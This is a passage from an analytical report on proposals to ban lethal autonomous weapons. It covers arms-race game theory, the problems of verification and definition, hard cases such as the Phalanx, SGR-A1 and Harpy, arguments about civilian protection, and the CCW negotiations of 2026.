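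An example, with numbers invented for this report, shows what Wallace and his critics each have to assume. Two states each choose whether to arm or to restrain themselves. Each gets 3 if both restrain themselves and 2 if both arm. If only one arms, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state gains one point by arming whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), yet if both arm, both end up worse off than if neither had.

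Now suppose that if either state arms, the weapons spread to terrorists and minor powers, which lowers both states' payoffs by *c*. The payoff for mutual restraint is still 3. The table shows the payoffs when *c* is 2, and what happens if civilian technology spreads the weapons whatever the two states do.

| What a state and its rival do | No spread | Arming causes the spread | The weapons spread anyway |
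|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| The state arms alone | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Both arm | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The state restrains alone | 1 | −1 | −1 |

In the middle column, a state whose rival is restrained gets 3 by restraint and only 2 by arming. Restraint is the better response to restraint for any *c* above 1. But if the rival arms, the harm occurs either way, and the state gets 0 by arming and −1 by holding back. The dilemma has become an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, but prefers to arm if the other arms.

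A state in that position has to guess whether its rival will hold back. On these numbers, restraint is the better choice only if the chance of that is greater than 1/*c*, which is one in two when *c* is 2 and one in four when *c* is 4. So a government might accept everything Russell says about proliferation and still arm, because it does not trust its rival.

The last column subtracts *c* from all four outcomes, so arming again gains a state one point whatever its rival does, and the game is once more a prisoner's dilemma. A terrorist threat can therefore be very serious without giving a state any reason for restraint. It gives a reason only to the extent that the weapons spread *more* because states arm. That difference may be close to zero for attacks with a few converted hobby drones, but large for attacks with tens of thousands.

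Wallace is right, then, if proliferation comes mainly from civilian technology or if states cannot trust each other. But a treaty can change the payoffs, as his critics argue, by imposing a penalty such as sanctions on any state caught arming. If the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds 1, it outweighs the one point a state gains by arming, and restraint becomes the best choice whatever the rival does. A penalty of 4 is enough if inspectors catch more than a quarter of cheats, but the penalty must exceed 20 if they catch only one in twenty.

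Someone must also be willing to punish violations, which is hard when the violator is a nuclear superpower. British and American leaders and officials had detected Soviet cheating when, by Leitenberg's count, they pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close its biological weapons programme. They did not succeed.

### Why autonomy is hard to verify

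AI systems have no physical signature comparable to those that nuclear inspectors can measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives a nuclear example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. Experts built a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

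Autonomy is especially hard to check because it can lie entirely in software. A drone that waits for its pilot's command and one that attacks without it may have the same camera, processor and explosive. An army could show inspectors the approved program and install a different one after they leave. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), which deals with civilian as well as military AI, concludes that satellites and other remote monitoring can find large AI facilities but have limited ability to identify software violations. On-site inspections do better, but states must agree to them.

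This makes some parts of a ban easier to enforce than others. A factory making millions of small armed drones would be hard to hide, whatever software they ran, and so would its purchases of motors and batteries. Verification might therefore work best against the swarms that Russell fears most. It would do much less to stop an army from quietly updating the remotely piloted drones it already has.

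Verifying the older treaties also depended heavily on industry. Meselson told Statecraft that the chemical manufacturers Monsanto and DuPont lent staff to help design inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Later talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed, which he blames on the American pharmaceutical trade association's belief that factory visits would hurt its members. Merck's chief executive told Meselson that his company would have welcomed the visits. The founders who offered the UN their engineers' advice in 2017 could also help design inspections. But inspection rights achieve little if governments don't use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but none has ever taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

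### The fear of falling behind

Heather Roff, a specialist in ethics and military technology who helped draft the 2015 letter, explained within weeks why governments might refuse its advice. Her Defense One article, *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots*, discusses the fear of relative gains, a state's worry that a rival will gain more than it does, even if both gain. She quotes Bob Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, who said that losing too much technical superiority would undermine conventional deterrence, make intervention overseas far more costly and add to instability in a crisis. If the Americans act on this fear, she argues, their competitors will want the same weapons, though she concedes in brackets that they "already want it", and the race will make older, cruder systems easier for everyone to obtain.

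Roff presents this fear as the cause of the race and therefore as a reason to prevent it, but it is just as much an obstacle to a ban. Suppose the states in the example care only about the gap between their scores. There is no gap if both arm or both hold back. If only one arms, it ends up 3 points ahead of the other. Each state therefore arms however large *c* is, because the harm from proliferation falls equally on both and doesn't change the gap.

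Russell's best answer is that a superpower has more to lose from cheap weapons than a weak state does. A superpower therefore has a reason for restraint even if it cares only about its lead. Unfortunately, the same imbalance gives a weaker rival an equally good reason to arm.

After his talk in Geneva in 2015, Russell found himself "extremely popular" with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and British. One would expect roughly the opposite if everyone had believed that autonomous weapons would help the weak against the strong. The weaker states may have expected to be the targets. Russell suspected that the Americans and British wanted to stay militarily superior to any enemy that might develop AI weapons, though in public their delegations argued that greater precision would protect civilians. He still hopes they will recognise that the case for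 restraint is the one they accepted for biological weapons.

The view that a leading state is safer staying ahead deserves more serious consideration than Russell's word "realpolitik" suggests. A state that leads can study the weapons, prepare defences and avoid surprise, whereas one that holds back has to rely on promises it may be unable to check. Google used a version of this reasoning in 2025 when it argued that democracies should lead in AI. But a lead in software may not last long if rivals can copy the software. In November 2026 the United States was still expected to oppose negotiations on a binding treaty, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). Russia was also expected to oppose them, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

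### Home-made drones against a superpower

Russell, Tegmark and Walsh, in their reply to Wallace, dismissed the idea that home-made drones could threaten a superpower. They needed this claim because preventing a race between states would make less difference if amateurs could already do serious damage. Their dismissal looks too confident after 1 June 2025, when Ukraine attacked air bases in Russia, a nuclear power, and destroyed bombers with small, smuggled drones.

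The drones were cheap, but a state security service ran the operation, and a terrorist group could buy similar drones far more easily than it could match that service's organisation. The three authors may therefore still be right about drones built and launched by a few people on their own, but they may have underrated what a weaker state can do with simple equipment.

The attack gives the self-interest argument mixed support. A much stronger state lost some of its most valuable aircraft to cheap drones, the kind of loss Russell says should worry the powerful. But human pilots flew these drones, so a ban confined to autonomous weapons would probably not have prevented the attack. The loss also did not persuade the Russian government, which refused to back an immediate ban sixteen months later, in October 2026, according to *Russia, US reject a ban on autonomous AI weapons* (Kitson, 2026).

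## What would a ban cover, and would it protect civilians?

The 2015 open letter called for a ban on "offensive" autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", but left the meaning of those terms open. It is therefore unclear whether the ban would cover the Ukrainian drones that hit Russian bombers in June 2025, which had human pilots but used software to finish the attack when they lost their link. The same uncertainty applies to several weapons that armies already own.

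### Four hard cases

Many warships carry a gun such as the Phalanx, which can detect, track and fire on an incoming missile without waiting for a sailor. *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (Galliott, 2015) argued that the Phalanx met the letter's definition, because it selects and attacks its own targets, and that nobody objected to it. Toby Walsh replied in The Conversation that the letter covers only offensive weapons and the Phalanx is defensive. Another critic, also writing in The Conversation, suspected a political motive for the exemption, since NATO, Israel, Japan and others had spent billions on such defences and would not support a ban on them.

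Russell exempts missile defences because of what they target, not because they are defensive. This distinction matters for Samsung's SGR-A1, a sentry gun in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. According to Walsh, in automatic mode it identifies and kills people up to four kilometres away unless they unambiguously raise their hands. By Russell's reasoning, a ban should cover the gun because it targets people. But a gun that guards a border is defensive, so the ban proposed in the letter would apparently not cover it, even though it does what the signatories feared most. Walsh cited the gun as proof that machines can kill without human intervention, but did not discuss whether his own letter would ban it.

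The Harpy, the radar-hunting munition that reached Libya, is offensive on most readings because an army sends it over enemy territory to destroy things. It is less clear whether the weapon is beyond meaningful human control, since the operator chooses the area, the time and the kind of target, but not the particular radar. The signatories did not specify whether control requires approving each target, in which case the ban would cover the Harpy, or only setting limits in advance, in which case it would not.

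The letter excludes weapons for which humans make all the targeting decisions. A pilot who locks on to a particular tank and lets software steer the drone for the last few seconds has made that decision, so the letter would allow the drone. But suppose that jamming cuts the link, the tank disappears behind a house, and the software has to work out which of three vehicles is the right one. The software is now making part of the choice, and the pilot can no longer call off the attack. The letter does not specify how long a pilot's decision stays valid. Only weapons like the letter's own example, a quadcopter that searches for people to kill, clearly fall under the ban.

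### Britain's narrow definition

In 2016 AI researchers wrote to the British government asking it to consider a ban. Michael Fallon, then defence secretary, replied, "It is too soon to ban something we simply cannot define". He added that fully autonomous systems did not exist and probably would not for many years, "if at all".

Russell quoted this reply in June 2023, in evidence to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). He thought that much of the difficulty came from Britain's definition of autonomous weapons. He said that the UN and the United States use similar definitions, which cover weapons that can locate, select and engage human targets without human intervention. The British definition required a machine to be capable of accepting "higher-level intent". Britain classed a weapon that follows identifiable rules as automated, which excluded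 most of what other countries call autonomous. Russell said that this definition describes "the empty set". Britain could promise never to build autonomous weapons and give up only "weapons that may never exist".

A definition this narrow also makes a treaty harder to negotiate. Negotiators can start from a broad category and ban only the weapons in it that meet further conditions, but they cannot narrow a category that is already empty. Russell found it odd that Britain renounced autonomous weapons while opposing a treaty against them. If these weapons could decide a war, that policy amounts to insisting that Britain's enemies may have them, which he called "military suicide". He thought Britain probably took this position because it considered existing law sufficient, since a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war is already illegal. He still regarded Britain as a good-faith participant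 in the talks.

Fallon's objection is a weak reason not to negotiate, because states can settle definitions during negotiations and a workable definition of an autonomous weapon was already available. It is stronger against the ban the researchers had proposed, because a government that wants to keep weapons like the Harpy and one that wants to abolish them could both sign a text on "meaningful human control" without resolving their disagreement.

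Russell suggested to the Lords that a treaty should also restrict the design of piloted weapons. A physical "air gap" would separate the onboard computer from the circuits that launch a missile or drop a grenade. The number of piloted weapons would also have to bear some relation to the number of piloting stations. These rules would stop an army from making its piloted drones autonomous just by changing their software after the inspectors left.

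Requiring an air gap would make a ban easier to check but harder for armies to accept. A drone that lost its link could not finish an attack, even if a person had already chosen the target, so armies would have to give up one of their answers to jamming. The rule also suits drones that drop grenades better than drones that explode on impact, since software may only need to steer an exploding drone into someone.

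### Would soldiers do better than machines?

Evan Ackerman, a journalist at *IEEE Spectrum*, opposed the ban within days of the letter's publication. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes his case. He thought that nobody could prevent armed autonomous robots from existing, so people should work on making them ethical. He argued that rules of engagement depend partly on facts that sensors can detect, such as whether a person has a weapon, is pointing it at you or has fired it. He compared the robots to self-driving cars, saying that a car 5% more likely to keep you safe than your own driving is worth having even though it sometimes crashes. He suggested that we would likewise be obliged to develop armed robots if they could reduce casualties.

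The roboticist Ronald Arkin made a more cautious case in Georgia Tech's *Ron Arkin Discusses Why a Ban on Warfighting Robots is Premature* (2015). He was "not averse to a ban", but wanted research to continue because machines might cause fewer civilian casualties and less property damage than human soldiers. This is plausible in some situations. A frightened soldier may shoot a civilian who reaches into a pocket, but a machine does not have to shoot first, because it has no life to protect.

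Galliott, a robotics researcher who had once backed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, went further and argued that people should welcome the weapons. He wrote that no robot really kills without human intervention, because people program it and a commander decides to use it. He thought the signatories were really afraid of sentient robots, which he believed would never exist. He argued that ship-defence guns cause no outcry because they operate far out at sea, where the risk to civilians is "virtually nil", and he wanted existing law to confine other autonomous weapons to similarly narrow circumstances. He called UN bans "virtually useless", pointing to people who had lost legs to recently laid landmines.

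Galliott and Walsh largely meant different things by human intervention. Galliott counted the programmer and the commander, while Walsh was concerned with what happens once the machine is on. Walsh also pointed out that the letter doesn't mention sentience, and that a weapon's existence is no reason not to ban it. China and the United States had both developed blinding lasers before the ban on them, and he knew of no battlefield where anyone was using them. States had destroyed 46 million antipersonnel mines since the treaty banning them. This is compatible with Galliott's point about recent victims, because a ban that some armies break can still save many people. But Walsh also called the ban on biological weapons very successful, which is hard to accept given the Soviet programme.

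Walsh's main complaint was that Galliott never described where an arms race would lead. The same omission weakens Ackerman's case, which compares one robot with one soldier in the same firefight.

Russell develops this point in his reply to the American and British delegations, who had argued that automation would make attacks more precise. He accepts that machines might come to recognise legitimate targets better than people do. But the delegations assumed that armies would use autonomous weapons much as they use piloted drones. If an autonomous weapon kills half as many civilians per strike but armies carry out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by 50%. Other users may also have different aims. A militia that wants to kill the members of one ethnic group would find a precise weapon more useful than a crude one.

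Piloted drones can hit small targets, but they have not protected civilians in Sudan. The American broadcaster NPR reported in November 2026 that the UN attributes 80% of that year's civilian deaths there to drones. This supports Russell's warning but doesn't prove that drones raised the total, because the figure doesn't show how many people the same forces would have killed with artillery.

Another problem with Ackerman's comparison with cars is that other drivers are not trying to fool the car. Russell told the Lords that an enemy who knows a weapon's recognition software could print a pattern on a tank that the software would identify as an ostrich, or one on a lamppost that it would identify as a tank. He thought developers could at least test whether a machine distinguishes soldiers from civilians. It would be much harder to test whether it can judge if an attack is necessary, or if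 the expected harm to civilians is proportionate to the military gain, because both depend on the wider military situation.

A ban would also sacrifice less civilian protection than one might conclude from Arkin's argument. Software that recognises civilians could still warn a human operator or block the shot, while the operator approved every target. Civilians would lose the benefit mainly where jamming or the speed of fighting makes human approval impractical. Armies most want autonomy in those situations, so the loss is real, but it is much smaller than the whole benefit of better recognition.

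When Human Rights Watch recruited Russell in 2013, it warned him in a letter that robots might mistake children with toy guns for soldiers. Russell now thinks campaigners helped steer the debate towards accuracy, and he calls the focus on accidental targeting "a strategic mistake". He thinks both sides' attention to accuracy distracts from how the weapons would change war and the balance of power. Better technology could also answer the objection that the weapons would make mistakes, but it would only strengthen the objection that they could be used for mass killing.

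In his evidence to the Lords, however, he said that autonomous weapons had progressed more slowly than most AI researchers expected, partly because American policymakers feared breaking the laws of war, above all by hitting the wrong people. A commander who knowingly launches a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers is in a worse legal position than one who makes an honest mistake. So the warnings about accidental targeting may have delayed the weapons, even if they failed to win a treaty.

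### A ban on small weapons only

In late 2019 Max Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston to look for a compromise. The group included AI researchers and experts on military affairs, arms control and diplomacy. After discussion that seemed to be going nowhere, they considered a limited ban that would set a minimum weight and a minimum explosive payload for autonomous weapons, so that states could build large ones but not small antipersonnel ones.

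Russell compares this to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Russia had developed a new musket ball that exploded after entering its victim. Russian diplomats feared that such a cruel weapon would start an arms race, so they called a conference at which states banned explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Russell says the ban still holds, at least approximately.

The ban's attraction for the major powers is that they could keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, so they would not have to fear a rival's surprise advance in these. It would cover the small drones that Russell thinks could become weapons of mass destruction. It also fits his argument better than the word "offensive" does. He told the Lords that the AI community saw "no good case for lethal anti-personnel weapons", whereas submarines raise separate questions about stability and accidental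 escalation, and operate where there are few civilians.

The treaty's reach would depend heavily on its minimum payload. Russell's imagined drone needs only three grams of explosive to kill a person at close range, while the Kargu-2 carries about 1,360 grams. If negotiators copied the figure of 400 grams as the minimum, they would outlaw the imagined drone and permit the Kargu-2. An attacker could build a swarm of larger drones instead, but each would cost more and take up more space. The treaty would still need to define autonomy unless it also banned small piloted drones, which armies now use in huge numbers.

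Russell thinks such an agreement would be "better than nothing" but far from ideal. States would in effect have accepted that machines may decide whom to kill. Manufacturers competing to make cheaper and more agile weapons would constantly push against the limit, and a black market would probably emerge. He attributes some of the success of the chemical and biological weapons bans to their moral simplicity. The chemical ban even forbids soldiers to use irritants that many countries allow their police to use.

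A size limit would not answer the Red Cross's moral objection. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions is a "moral red line", and that better technology cannot fix the problem. An autonomous tank would cross that line just as a tiny quadcopter would. Whether the compromise is acceptable therefore depends on what the ban is for. A size limit would do much to prevent cheap mass killing, but little to protect civilians near a large autonomous weapon that makes a mistake.

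### The negotiations in 2026

The CCW's expert group finished three years of work on 4 September 2026 by adopting a report by consensus. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript titled *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (United Nations). He said it describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that the laws of war apply, and requires human judgement and control, with some detail on how people should exercise them. It also covers accountability and ways to reduce risk. The states agreed on all this as possible elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding.

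Austria told the same meeting that the result was well below its expectations because a few delegations had got important paragraphs deleted at the last minute. Austria and many others wanted the November Review Conference to begin negotiating a protocol. In 2022 Russell had counted 30 countries in favour of a treaty. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number at 98. In a video message, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

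NPR reported that Russia delayed the conference on its first day by objecting to the agenda, and that the United States then proposed five years of discussion about nonbinding guidelines. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the changes to the draft. Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the drafters had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the prohibitions and restrictions.

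The final agreement gives states until 2028 to work out a possible accord, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that the agreement leaves open whether future measures will be legally binding. Any one of the 128 member states can still block the result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty.

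The four governments differ more than the outcome suggests:

- **United States.** It opposes binding rules. Its proposal for nonbinding guidelines resembles the nonbinding code of conduct that it called for in 2021.
- **Russia.** It told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could help armies comply with the laws of war, and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control.
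- **China.** It welcomed the expert group's report and supported developing further rules within the CCW, by consensus. Its short statement in September did not address whether the rules should be binding.
- **United Kingdom.** It also welcomed the report, and wanted a new mandate that could command broad support within the CCW. It did not call for a treaty in its September statement.

Russell predicted in 2022 that diplomats would have to turn to the UN General Assembly, which does not require unanimity. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in one of the Assembly's committees, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such a resolution is not binding, but a majority could use the Assembly to adopt a treaty. Russia opposes moving the subject out of the CCW.

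Russell's precedent is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the Assembly adopted in 1996 after a body that works by consensus had failed to agree on it. That treaty has still not entered into force, because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. The landmine treaty is more encouraging, because its supporters negotiated it outside the CCW and brought it into force without the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could stigmatise them and close factories in the countries that joined, but it would not stop mass production in the countries most capable of it.
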